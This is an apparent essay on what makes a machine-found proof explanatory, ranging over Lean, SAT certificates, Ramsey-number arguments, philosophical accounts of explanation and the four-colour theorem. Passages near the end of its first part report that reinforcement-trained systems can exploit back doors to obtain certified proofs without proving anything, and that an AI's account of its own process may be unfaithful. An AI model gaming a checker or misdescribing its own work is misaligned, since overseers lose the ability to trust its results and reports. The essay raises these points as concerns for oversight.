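# What counts as an adequate explanation of a machine-found proof

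## What a machine-found proof is and what an explanation of it could be

A theorem is a mathematical statement that somebody has proved, and a proof is an argument that leads to the statement from things mathematicians already accept. For most of history, people found the arguments, and other people read them and decided whether to believe them. Computers now do much of the finding and some of the deciding. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers thin out. He had worked with Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. The proof ran to seventeen million lines of code, and the four-page note released with it did not give the argument. Within a day dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines and several independent checking programs had accepted it (Fukui, 2026, *The Referee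 Was Right, and So Was Lean*), but nobody had yet written it out for a human reader.

So mathematicians had a certified answer to one of the best-known questions in their subject, but no explanation yet of why it was correct. What would count as such an explanation is less obvious than it sounds.

### Proofs that a program can check

Ordinary written proofs leave out steps that the reader is expected to supply, often where the writer puts "clearly" or cites a known result. A formal proof includes every step, and each follows from stated axioms by a fixed rule, so a program can check it without understanding the subject. People write formal proofs in software called a proof assistant, which also checks them. Most of the recent AI results use a proof assistant called Lean. Its users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that anyone can build on. Translating a written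 proof into a formal one is called formalisation, or autoformalisation when an AI system does it.

In a talk, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), gives a very small formal proof in Lean. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1, so to prove that 3 is odd, one has to supply a suitable k. Lean computes 2k + 1 and checks whether the result is 3, so it accepts k = 1 and rejects k = 2, which gives 5. To prove that the square of every odd number is odd, one has to supply a formula instead of a single number. If n = 2k + 1, then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, so the formula 2k² + 2k works.

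Few people write every elementary step by hand. They use tactics, small programs that fill in many steps at once. Tactics can have bugs, but these don't make accepted proofs less reliable. According to Lean's reference manual, every tactic must produce a proof in a simple core language, which a small component called the kernel then accepts or rejects. Only the kernel has to be trusted, whether a person, a tactic or an AI system wrote the proof.

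The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. If someone had mistyped the definition above as n = 2k + 2, a correctly working kernel would accept a proof that 4 is odd.

Fukui, a psychiatrist and an outsider to mathematics, describes how having to supply every step exposed a gap in a sixty-page manuscript arguing that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. One step relied on certain expressions not being squares of polynomials, but the argument needed their values never to be square numbers. The first condition does not imply the second. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. Lean did not identify this error, but it accepted the rest of the argument only after Fukui wrote the missing claim as an explicit hypothesis, which made it plain that the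 manuscript did not prove it.

### Two ways a machine finds a proof

Some programs work through cases. A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a list of constraints on variables that can each be true or false, and either finds values that meet all the constraints or establishes that there are none. Heule and Kullmann (2017), in *The Science of Brute Force*, illustrate the method with a puzzle in which each of the numbers 1 to 9 must be coloured red or blue so that no three different numbers a, b and c with a + b = c have the same colour. This can be done for the numbers 1 to 8, by making 1, 2, 4 and 8 red and the others blue, but it is impossible once 9 is included.

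There are 512 ways to colour nine numbers red or blue, and a naive program would try them all. A solver instead guesses some of the colours and works out what they force. Suppose 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3, and 4 must be red, because 1 + 3 = 4. That forces 6 to be blue, which forces 7 and 9 to be red. But 2 + 7 = 9, and all three are now red. This chain rules out 128 colourings, and five more like it rule out the rest.

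If a colouring works, anyone can check it in a moment. The claim that no colouring works is much harder to check, and solvers are complicated programs that may contain mistakes. So the solver also writes a certificate, which lets a machine confirm the result without anyone understanding it. In the puzzle, the certificate opens with a line meaning "1 and 3 are not both blue". A much simpler program checks this line by assuming that both are blue and following the forced colours until they clash. Certificates for research problems can be enormous. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider 2026) describes a tool that turns a certificate into a named Lean theorem while the solver is still running. In a test on a problem about hexagons in the plane, the tool passed 174 terabytes of certificates through the checker without storing any of them. Other people can cite the resulting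 theorem, but they would have to repeat the computation to see the certificates again. They must also trust slightly more than Lean's kernel, because the checker runs as compiled code and Lean records its result as an extra axiom.

An agent built on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, proposes an argument, a proof assistant checks it, and the agent revises whatever failed. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) contrasts this method with step-by-step symbolic search, which soon has too many options to explore. A model that has learned from a large body of mathematics is good at suggesting a promising direction but less good at getting the details right. The proof assistant makes up for that weakness and gives a clear signal of success, from which a system such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof can learn without a human judge. The scale has grown quickly, and Fukui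 cites Anthropic's announcement of September 2026 that Claude had completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, largely on its own, in eleven days and more than thirteen million lines.

The two methods can also be combined. In Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025), Marijn Heule, who has settled several open problems with SAT solvers, suggests that a language model could break a statement into pieces, a solver could prove or refute each piece, and Lean could check that the pieces add up to the whole statement. People can also build on what a machine finds. In the research for *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026), a solver unexpectedly produced a counterexample to a long-standing question about the fair division of goods. The researchers then used a second solver to look for patterns in the counterexample, and based their paper on what they learned.

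### Three requests in one

"Explain your reasoning" can be a request for the argument for the theorem, for how someone or something found that argument, or for what happened inside the machine. Nobody needs to separate these in ordinary conversation, but it helps to do so with machine proofs because an answer to one may be useless as an answer to another.

In the colouring puzzle, the argument is the set of six chains, each ending in a clash. The story of its discovery would include who thought of using a solver and what they had tried before. The solver's steps are also recorded. It began with the number 1 because 1 occurs in more constraints than any other number, and it chose its later guesses by similar counts. This account of the machine is complete and true, but it does little to show why sums of whole numbers behave this way.

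Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré's observation that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another, and do not feel they have understood the proof until they do. An account of how the proof was discovered can explain this. Tao (2026) similarly writes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that authors can help others absorb a result by describing their insights and false starts. Tao adds that current AI tools, especially proprietary ones, are opaque about how they solve problems.

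Even explaining how the machine found the proof is hard when the machine is a language model. A solver's rule for choosing its next guess fits in a sentence, but a neural network's rules are spread over its parameters, and Avigad calls them impossible to describe explicitly. We can ask the model how it found a proof, but even if the proof is correct, the answer may not be faithful, meaning that it matches the process it describes. A system might find a proof after thousands of failed attempts and then write an elegant version in which every step looks inevitable. That version could explain the theorem very well but mislead readers about how the system found the proof.

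### Correct results and intelligible methods

We can therefore judge a machine's proof by two standards. It is correct if it establishes the theorem, and intelligible if a person can follow how the argument works and why it goes the way it does.

When people found the proofs, having a proof usually meant understanding it, because mathematicians checked proofs by understanding them. A typical proof written out formally would be extremely long, and a single wrong step would ruin it, so a reader's confidence can hardly come from working through the formal version mentally. Avigad's solution is that readers understand proofs rather than check them formally. Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* makes a similar point, that people are usually not very good at checking formal correctness but quite good at detecting weak points. An argument that nobody could follow therefore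 had little chance of acceptance. Tao argues more broadly that solving problems, developing techniques and training students used to advance together, so mathematicians could measure one and assume the others. Tools that pursue only solved problems can advance that goal without the others.

The fit was never perfect. Thurston's example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in June 1993. Experts quickly came to believe it on the strength of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Refereeing then exposed a gap in the proof they had accepted, as Fukui recounts. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later, confirming that the experts had been right about the theorem.

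A short, checkable proof does not always satisfy readers either. Avigad gives the example of an old theorem that if two numbers are each the sum of two squares, so is their product. One proof is a line of school algebra, (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Multiplying out both sides shows that it holds, but it is unclear how anyone would think of the right-hand side. Another proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Each such number has a "norm", a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Sums of two squares are norms, so the result follows. Philosophers have tried to say what makes a proof like the second one explanatory, and length is evidently not the only factor.

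### Thurston's case for understanding

Thurston's essay is the usual reference for the view that mathematics aims at understanding. He asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics rather than how they prove theorems, because the second question assumes that progress consists of theorems. Many mathematicians were unhappy when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a massive computation. Thurston thought they wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and he did not think they doubted the result. He compared them to a beginner who has a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then finds that the printout is not what he wanted.

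Part of Thurston's evidence comes from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, and published them in a style that newcomers found forbidding. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field. Later, working on three-dimensional spaces, he put his effort into notes, lectures and background ideas, and many researchers joined the field. He concluded that other mathematicians had needed his ways of thinking rather than his proof of a particular theorem. Two episodes in one career are weak evidence for a general rule, and Thurston gives another cause for the exodus, which is that he had left other people too few theorems to take credit for.

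*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston's essay without its context. Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had pushed against speculative mathematics and had named some of his work as an example of insight without a fully published proof. He defended that work and said explicitly that he did not want weaker standards of proof. In their rejoinder, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn granted much of what he said, but they wrote that understanding comes on many levels and that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating to the needs of others.

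Thurston wrote that formal proofs were, for the present, "out of reach and mostly irrelevant". By March 2026 Mathlib held more than 200,000 theorems, by de Moura's count, so formal proofs are no longer out of reach. Whether they are irrelevant to what mathematicians want is still disputed. Heule told Quanta Magazine that understanding in mathematics is "highly overrated". He argued that nobody alive understands all of mathematics, that mathematicians build on pieces someone reputable has checked, and that a machine's check justifies this reliance better than most written proofs do. Thurston had left room for this view, since he noted that people sometimes want a result only in order to quote it. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) uses a hypothetical case to show that Heule's position leaves out the ideas a proof can supply. If a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's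 Last Theorem in 1990, mathematicians could have stopped wondering whether the theorem held, but all the ideas for which they now value Wiles's proof would still have been undiscovered.

### What an explanation might be for

Heule and Thurston have different users of a proof in mind. An explanation might serve at least four purposes, and which matters most is an open question.

Someone may only need to trust the result. Heule and Kullmann hold that in questions of safety and security, knowledge matters more than understanding, as long as the answer is trustworthy. This is closely comparable to the mathematical case, because looking for a fault in a hardware design is essentially the same task as looking for a colouring that works. An engineer who relies on such a proof needs to know what the formal statement means and which software to trust, but may have no interest in how the argument works.

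A person who wants to learn needs a fuller and different kind of explanation. Thurston listed several ways to think about the derivative of a function, among them the slope of a tangent, a speed, and the best linear approximation, and remarked that the differences between them start to disappear once these ideas are translated into precise formal definitions. Good prose does not guarantee learning either. Tao warns that an AI system can polish a proof too much. When a human author apologises for a clumsy passage or takes unusual care over a lemma, the reader learns which parts are difficult. A text that makes every step look equally easy is hard to learn from.

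An explanation may also be needed to reuse a proof's methods. Fukui speaks of an "understanding debt" after the Riemann proof, because methods travel only through minds, and nobody can carry a device to the next problem unless someone sees why it works. Avigad's theory makes this testable by treating understanding as a set of abilities, including the ability to find similar proofs. One can give a reader the explanation and then a related problem. But Avigad deliberately leaves open what can have these abilities, and allows for neural networks as well as people. If that is right, Fukui's claim may be too strong, at least if "minds" means human minds, because an AI system might carry a method from problem to problem even if no person could say what the method was.

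Finally, whoever is responsible for an AI system may want to oversee it and may not care about the theorem. De Moura quotes Tao's warning that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, is very good at finding back doors that let the system obtain a certified proof without proving anything. A sound kernel prevents this, but it doesn't show what else the system tried or how the system would behave on a task that no kernel can check. For that, an overseer needs a faithful account of the process, which even a perfect exposition of the theorem doesn't provide.

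## One theorem proved by enumeration and by an idea

Among any six people there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Mathematicians draw the people as points and join every two with a line, red if they know each other and blue if they don't. The claim is that every such colouring contains a triangle with three sides of one colour. This claim belongs to Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. According to the survey *Small Ramsey Numbers* (Radziszowski 1994, last revised April 2026), it was a problem in a Hungarian contest in 1947 and in the American Putnam competition in 1953.

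### Checking every colouring

Six people form 15 pairs, and each pair is red or blue, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 colourings. A program can write each colouring as a string of 15 zeros and ones and check the 20 possible trios in each until it finds one whose three pairs have the same colour. It finds one in every colouring, which proves the theorem.

A patient person could do the same with less work. Two colourings that differ only in which person is which have the same pattern, and there are only 156 patterns. Swapping red and blue pairs them off, which leaves 78 to check. Someone could draw all 78 on a few sheets of paper and mark a triangle in each, so an exhaustive proof can be surveyable and need not involve a machine. But a reader who had checked 77 of the drawings would still not know why the last one had to contain a triangle.

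### Looking at one person

Any one of the six, say Ana, has links to the five others. Two red links and two blue ones would make only four, so at least three of the five share a colour. Suppose three are red, so that Ana knows Ben, Cem and Dee. If any two of those three know each other, they and Ana are three mutual acquaintances. Otherwise, Ben, Cem and Dee are three mutual strangers. If the three links are blue, the same argument works with the colours exchanged.

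This argument covers all 32,768 colourings at once, because it uses only the fact that Ana has five links. It also shows why the number is six. In a group of five, each person has four links, which can split two and two. If anyone has three links of one colour, the argument applies again and there is a single-colour triangle. A colouring without such a triangle must therefore give each person exactly two red links. The red links then form closed loops, and there must be one loop through all five people, since a loop of three would be a red triangle. The five can therefore sit at a round table so that each knows only the two people in the neighbouring seats.

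There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to seat five people at a round table, or 12 if we ignore direction, so exactly 12 of the 1,024 colourings have no single-coloured triangle. A program that checked all 1,024 would also report 12, but its count would not show the connection with the seating plans.

### What else the argument proves

Write R(s, t) for the smallest number of people that guarantees s mutual acquaintances or t mutual strangers. The theorem about six people, together with the round table, says that R(3, 3) = 6. The argument about Ana gives a general bound:

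R(s, t) ≤ R(s − 1, t) + R(s, t − 1)

To prove it, take a group of people whose size equals the right-hand side and choose one of them. This person must have at least R(s − 1, t) red links or at least R(s, t − 1) blue ones, since otherwise there would be too few links to reach everyone else. If there are enough red links, the person's acquaintances include either t mutual strangers, as required, or s − 1 mutual acquaintances, and adding the chosen person gives s mutual acquaintances. The blue case is similar.

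Among t people, either two know each other or all are strangers, so R(2, t) = t. Therefore R(3, 3) ≤ 3 + 3 = 6, and repeating the step gives a bound for every s and t. No list of colourings could establish all these bounds, since there are infinitely many cases, and even single cases soon become too large to list. With a small refinement, the argument proves in a few lines that any 18 people include four who all know each other or four who are all strangers, while a list of the colourings for 18 people would have 2¹⁵³ entries, or about 10⁴⁶.

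The argument also extends to three colours. Among 17 people, each person has 16 links, and at least six of those links have the same colour, say green. If any two of the six people at the other ends are joined by a green link, they form a green triangle with the first person. Otherwise the links among those six use only two colours, and the original theorem gives a triangle of one colour. *Small Ramsey numbers in Lean* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives formal proofs that 18 and 17 are the exact values, along with R(3, 3) = 6 and several others.

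Enumeration can still reveal a fact that the argument about Ana misses. Counting the one-coloured triangles in all 32,768 colourings would show that there are always at least two, while the argument produces only one. A different idea explains the second. Call a triangle mixed if it has sides of both colours. A red side meets a blue one at exactly two corners of a mixed triangle. Each person's five links form at most 2 × 3 = 6 pairs with different colours, so six people have at most 36 such corners, enough for 18 mixed triangles. There are 20 triangles in all, so at least two have a single colour. For five people, the same count allows all 10 triangles to be mixed, so none has to have a single colour.

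### Where the idea runs out

The refinement needed for 18 people uses the difference between odd and even numbers. Suppose nine people included no three mutual acquaintances and no four mutual strangers. Nobody could have four red links, because R(2, 4) = 4, and nobody could have six blue ones, because R(3, 3) = 6. Everyone has eight links, so everyone would have exactly three red and five blue. The red links would then have 27 ends in total, which is impossible because each link has two ends and the total must be even. So R(3, 4) is at most 9, although the general bound gives 10. The same argument lowers the general bound by one whenever both numbers on its right-hand side are even. Radziszowski credits it to Greenwood and Gleason, who used it in 1955 to find several of the first exact values.

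| | General bound alone | With the refinement | Known value |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(3, 3) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| R(3, 4) | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| R(3, 5) | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| R(4, 4) | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| R(3, 6) | 21 | 19 | 18 |
| R(4, 5) | 35 | 31 | 25 |
| R(5, 5) | 70 | 62 | between 43 and 46 |

The bound is exact for the first four rows, then gets further from the true values. Other ideas close some of the gaps. For example, Kejriwal's proof that R(3, 6) = 18 needs no computer search. But Kejriwal also shows that one standard method, counting links, cannot by itself prove that R(3, 7) is at most 23, which is its true value. For R(3, 8) and R(4, 5), mathematicians had to rely on massive computations.

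The exact value of R(5, 5) is unknown. Geoffrey Exoo found a colouring for 42 people in 1989 that avoids both kinds of group of five, so R(5, 5) is at least 43. Angeltveit and McKay (2024) proved the best known upper bound in *R(5,5) ≤ 46*. They could not list every colouring for 46 people, because there are more than 10³¹¹. They started much as the argument about Ana does. In a colouring with no group of five, one person's acquaintances cannot include four mutual acquaintances or five mutual strangers. Since R(4, 5) = 25, nobody has more than 24 acquaintances, and the same reasoning limits strangers to 24. Each person has 45 others to consider, and therefore has between 21 and 24 of each.

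A count over trios, similar to the one for mixed triangles, then shows that some people's circles must be unusually dense. Angeltveit and McKay listed about 376,000 possible patterns for such a circle. Their programs tried to fit pairs of these patterns together and ruled out enough combinations to complete the proof. This took about 30 years of processor time. McKay repeated the whole computation with separate programs and mostly different methods, which took about another 50 years.

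So ideas made the search possible, but the search does not explain why the answer should be near 43, the value most specialists expect. Gasarch (2024), in *Progress on R(5). Will there be more?*, judged that the work on particular values had been clever but produced little that generalises, unlike the work on R(k, k) for large k. Gasarch also asked Radziszowski, Angeltveit and McKay whether AI or SAT solvers would help. All three thought they would not, although a reader pointed out that the new proof had used a SAT solver.

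AI has since improved bounds on other Ramsey numbers. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, raised nine lower bounds with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves search programs. In *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (2026), an OpenAI coding agent raised two more. It found its first new colouring less than two hours after its user asked for a better bound. Each of these results is a colouring, which proves that a certain number of people is too few but does not explain why a larger number would be enough.

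### What makes a proof explanatory

The argument about Ana seems to explain the theorem about six people, while the list of colourings only shows that it is true. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about what this difference is.

Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof visibly depends on a "characterizing property", which distinguishes the object in the theorem from others in its family. *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains that, on this account, we should be able to substitute another object and see the theorem fail or change. Steiner's example was a proof that √2 is not a fraction. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². But every square has an even number of 2s among its prime factors, so a² has an even number and 2b² an odd number, and they cannot be equal. If we replace 2 with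 4, a² and 4b² both have an even number of 2s, so the argument fails, as it should, because √4 is a whole number.

The argument about Ana fits this account well. In a group of six, everyone has five links. In a group of five, everyone has four, which can split evenly, and we can see the theorem fail. The exhaustive proof can be varied too, since changing a 6 to a 5 in the program raises the number of exceptions from 0 to 12. But Steiner required the dependence to be evident from the proof itself, and we can't tell from the output for six people what the run for five will produce. This seems enough to distinguish the two proofs. A more serious problem for his account is that critics have found explanatory proofs that do not fit it, so he may have identified only one way for a proof to explain.

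Philip Kitcher's 1981 account of explanation applies to a whole body of reasoning instead of a single proof. On his view, we explain by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument, used repeatedly. One such pattern is to choose one person, sort the others by colour and apply a smaller case. We can use it to prove the theorem about six people and the result for three colours, and to derive a bound for every R(s, t).

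But "list every case and check it" is also a pattern, and it applies to every finite problem in mathematics. If we simply count results, exhaustive search unifies more than any idea does. Kitcher partly answered this by also requiring patterns to be stringent, meaning that arguments with the same pattern must share much of their structure. Two exhaustive proofs may share only the instruction to check everything. Stringency is a matter of degree, though. A SAT solver follows quite specific rules and settles problems from many fields, and it is unclear why, on Kitcher's account, its proofs should not count as explanatory.

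Marc Lange holds that it makes sense to ask for an explanation only if a result has some striking feature, and that a proof explains the feature by tracing it to a similar one in the set-up. One of his examples uses the number keys of a calculator. Typing the digits of any row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321. All sixteen such numbers are divisible by 37. Sixteen divisions prove this, but they make it look like a coincidence. A second proof uses the fact that the three digits always rise or fall in equal steps, so we can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d. The number is then 1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 = 37 × 33. On Lange's account, this proof explains the result because it traces the common divisor to a structure that all sixteen numbers share.

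For the six people, the striking feature is that 32,768 colourings, many of them very different, all contain a one-coloured triangle. In the list, these are 32,768 separate facts. The argument about Ana derives the triangle from something all the colourings share, which is that everyone has five links. Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, treats beauty and explanatory power as separate virtues and asks how they are related, so he does not mean that the better proof is simply more elegant.

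However, what counts as striking seems to depend on the audience. Few people would call it striking that R(4, 5) is 25, but a mathematician might want to know why it isn't 24. Lange could reply that the question may have no answer beyond the proof. He says this of an ordinary integral whose value happens to be 4, since nothing about that result calls for explanation. If exact Ramsey numbers are like the integral, there may be no idea behind the value of R(5, 5) to find, and nothing known about R(5, 5) rules this out.

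Avigad treats understanding as a set of abilities, so on his account we can compare the two proofs by what a reader of each can then do. Someone who has followed the argument about Ana can reconstruct it from memory, find the 12 exceptions for five people and work out the case of three colours. Someone with the list can find a triangle in any given colouring of six people and test guesses such as the one about two triangles. So the list gives some understanding too, though much less of it carries over to other problems. Work on R(5, 5) shows such a difference in real research. In *Study of Exoo's Lower Bound for Ramsey number R(5,5)*, Ge, Jayasooriya and colleagues (2022) replaced the computer check of Exoo's colouring with short arguments, then used what they had learned to study variations on the colouring, including some for 43 people with very few one-coloured groups of five.

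One worry about this account is that the same proof gives different readers different abilities. A specialist might see a pattern in the list that a beginner would miss, and the list would then be explanatory only for the specialist. Avigad accepts that talk of understanding is vague and depends on context, and suggests making it precise by saying which abilities we have in mind. D'Alessandro and Lehet (2024), in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, likewise hold that a piece of mathematics is explanatory if it produces the right type of understanding, which they define by the objectives that an explanation has to meet. These answers are reasonable, but they mean that we can't call a proof explanatory without saying for whom and for what.

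### Doubts about mathematical explanation

Some philosophers think these accounts describe something that hardly exists. Steiner wrote that mathematicians "routinely distinguish" proofs that explain from proofs that merely demonstrate. Michael Resnik and David Kushner replied in 1987 that mathematicians "rarely describe themselves as explaining" anything, and in 2013 Mark Zelcer published a paper called *Against mathematical explanation*.

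Part of this dispute is about how mathematicians talk, which researchers can measure. Mejía Ramos and colleagues searched all the papers uploaded to the preprint server arXiv between January and August 2009 for explanatory language. Mathematicians did describe themselves or their work as explaining mathematics, but about half as often as physicists did for physics. This finding counts against both extremes, but it doesn't settle whether there are explanations in mathematics, since people can explain things without using the word.

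A deeper reason for doubt is that the theorem about six people could not have been false. When we explain why a bridge fell, we usually say what would have kept it standing, but it is hard to say what would have happened if the theorem had failed. Steiner's account contains a possible answer. He avoided the idea of an essential property because mathematical truths are all supposed to be necessary, and he varied the object instead. For this theorem, that means asking what happens with five people.

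A sceptic could also agree that the argument about Ana is better than the list, because it is shorter, more general and easier to remember, but deny that calling it "explanatory" adds anything to those reasons. Avigad notes that people assess proofs for simplicity, generality and depth as well as for explanation. Perhaps a theory of explanation has nothing left to describe once we have named all these other virtues, and "this proof explains the theorem" is just a convenient way to say that a proof has several of them.

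D'Alessandro (2020), in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, argues instead that some mathematical explanations don't depend on explanatory proofs. His main example is Galois theory, which explains why a formula can solve some polynomial equations and not others. Philosophers have often located this explanation in a particular proof, but he disputes this. If he is right, a machine-found theorem could have a good explanation even if nobody found a more illuminating proof of it.

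### Whether mathematicians agree

We might expect mathematicians to apply "explanatory" inconsistently if it were only a loose compliment, and early evidence suggested that they do. In 2015 Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. Proofs rated as explanatory tended also to be rated as useful, precise and not intricate. In a second study, 112 mathematicians rated the same proof on 20 adjectives and did not agree closely. "Explanatory" was not among the 20, so the second study is only indirect evidence about how mathematicians use that word.

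Mejía Ramos and colleagues used a more direct method. They took nine arguments for one simple proposition, that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Thirty-eight research mathematicians, 16 in Auckland and 22 at Rutgers, each saw 20 pairs of these arguments and chose the one in each pair that better explained why the proposition holds. The researchers told them not to consider how a particular audience might receive an argument. They then used the 760 choices to calculate a score for each argument. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely a mathematician was to prefer the higher-scoring argument.

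To measure agreement, they repeatedly split the mathematicians into two random groups and compared the groups' scores. The correlation for the combined sample was 0.947, where 1 would mean complete agreement and 0 no relationship. The scores from Auckland and Rutgers also matched closely, with a correlation of 0.909, and so did those of pure and applied mathematicians.

| Argument | Score |
|---|---|
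| Factorisation written as ordinary prose | 1.52 |
| Factorisation stated in one line | 1.23 |
| Substitution of y + 1 for x | 1.01 |
| Proof by contradiction | 0.78 |
| Proof of the contrapositive | 0.56 |
| Factorisation in two columns, with every step justified | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | −0.25 |
| Picture of a cube changing shape | −1.97 |
| Numerical estimate by computer | −2.70 |

Many authors in the philosophical literature present pictures as especially explanatory and proofs by contradiction as poor explanations, but here the proof by contradiction scored far above the picture. With only one example of each kind, this shows only that the claims have exceptions. None of the nine arguments was an exhaustive proof. The computer estimate came last, but it showed only that the solutions were very close to 1 and 4, whereas an exhaustive proof establishes its theorem, so its low score is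 little evidence about exhaustive proofs.

The most informative comparison is between the prose and two-column versions of the factorisation, which give the same mathematical argument but differ mainly in that the two-column version is much more detailed. Based on their scores, a mathematician would prefer the prose version about 85% of the time. If explanatory value lay only in the underlying reasons, as Steiner's account suggests, the two should have scored about the same. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail hindered readers who did not need it. If so, translating every step of a formal proof into English may not explain it well to such readers.

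The findings also bear on Lange's view, because the equation has no obviously striking feature, yet the mathematicians agreed on which arguments explained it better. Lange could answer that they had to choose one of each pair and may not have thought that either really explained anything. Their agreement does not refute the sceptic either, because they may have been agreeing about simplicity or ease of reading. But it does show that mathematicians judge explanations much more consistently than they would if "explanatory" were just a loose compliment, at least for an equation they all understand. If explanation depends on what readers already know, mathematicians should agree less about long or specialised proofs. Mejía Ramos and colleagues left that prediction for others to test.

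## The four-colour theorem and the Robbins conjecture

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that four colours were enough to keep neighbouring counties different. The four-colour theorem says that four are enough for every map on a flat sheet, if each country is in one piece and countries touching only at a point may share a colour. There are infinitely many maps, so a computer can't check them all as it can the 32,768 colourings for six people. Appel and Haken needed an argument that reduced the problem to a finite list before they could use a computer in 1976.

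### A smallest map that needs five colours

The plan of their proof goes back to Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a mistaken proof in 1879. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer. Kempe argued that this smallest map cannot exist, because it must contain a country we can remove and later put back without needing a fifth colour.

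Kempe first proved that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. If that country has three or fewer, we can shrink it to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and restore the country in a colour that none of its neighbours has.

Four neighbours may use up all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in order around the missing country. Starting at the red neighbour, we collect every country we can reach by passing only through red and green ones. If this chain does not include the green neighbour, we swap red and green throughout the chain. The colouring is still valid, and the red neighbour is now green, so red is free for the missing country. If the chain includes the green neighbour, it forms a loop through the missing country that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. A chain of blue and yellow countries that starts at the blue neighbour cannot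 cross this loop to reach the yellow neighbour, so we can swap its colours and free blue instead.

Kempe needed two colour swaps for a country with five neighbours, but Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890 that making one can spoil the other. The eventual proof replaced that single country with larger groups of countries, called configurations, for which Kempe's method does work.

### A list that no map can avoid

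Appel and Haken needed an unavoidable list of reducible configurations to rule out a smallest map that needs five colours. A list is unavoidable if every candidate for such a map contains at least one configuration from it. A configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in such a map.

They found the list by a method called discharging, which Heinrich Heesch had introduced. Each country with k neighbours gets a charge of 6 − k, so a country with five neighbours has a charge of 1, one with six has 0 and one with seven has −1. If exactly three countries meet at every corner, which we may assume, the charges add up to 12. Let F be the number of countries (counting the area outside as one), E the number of borders and N the number of corners. The total charge is 6F − 2E, because each border counts once for each of the two countries beside it. Three borders end at each corner and each border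 has two ends, so 3N = 2E. By Euler's formula, N − E + F = 2, and substituting for N gives 6F − 2E = 12.

We now move some of the charge between neighbours. The total stays at 12, so some country must still have a positive charge afterwards, and we can work out what its surroundings must look like. In a simple rule that Appel and Haken use as an illustration, every country with five neighbours gives a charge of 1/5 to each neighbour that has seven or more neighbours.

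- A country with five neighbours starts with 1 and gives it all away unless one of its neighbours has only five or six.
- A country with six neighbours starts with 0 and receives nothing.
- A country with seven neighbours starts with −1, so it becomes positive only if at least six of them have five neighbours each. Two of those six must be next to each other.
- A country with eight neighbours starts with −2 and can receive at most 8/5. Larger countries fall even further short.

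A discharging argument of a few lines shows that every map whose countries all have at least five neighbours contains either two adjacent countries with five neighbours each, or one with five next to one with six. The argument covers infinitely many maps, but it doesn't prove the four-colour theorem, because neither configuration is reducible. Appel and Haken had to find more elaborate discharging rules that led only to reducible configurations.

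### What the computer checked

To test whether a configuration is reducible, a program lists every way to colour the ring of countries around it with four colours. It needs the full list because the rest of the map can be coloured with four colours once we remove the configuration, but we don't know which colours the ring will have. The program marks the colourings that extend inwards to the configuration. It then marks each colouring that a Kempe swap can turn into a marked one, however the chains run outside the ring, and repeats this until it can mark no more. If it has marked every colouring, the configuration is reducible. For some configurations, Appel and Haken needed a stronger method of George Birkhoff's, which replaces the configuration with something smaller instead of just removing it.

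Each extra country in a configuration's ring roughly triples the number of colourings. The largest rings in the proof have 14 countries, and checking a configuration with a ring that size involves about 20 million cases.

Appel and Haken began in 1972 with a program that carried out the discharging. They improved it for years, and by 1975 it was combining their tricks in ways that they found cleverer than their own. But later changes would have required rewriting too much of it, so they dropped the program and did the final discharging by hand. About 500 times, they met a neighbourhood without a configuration that the computer could reduce, and altered the rules to move the charge elsewhere. They analysed some 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, while the machines analysed more than 2,000 configurations, of which the final proof used 1,482. The work took 1,200 hours on three computers.

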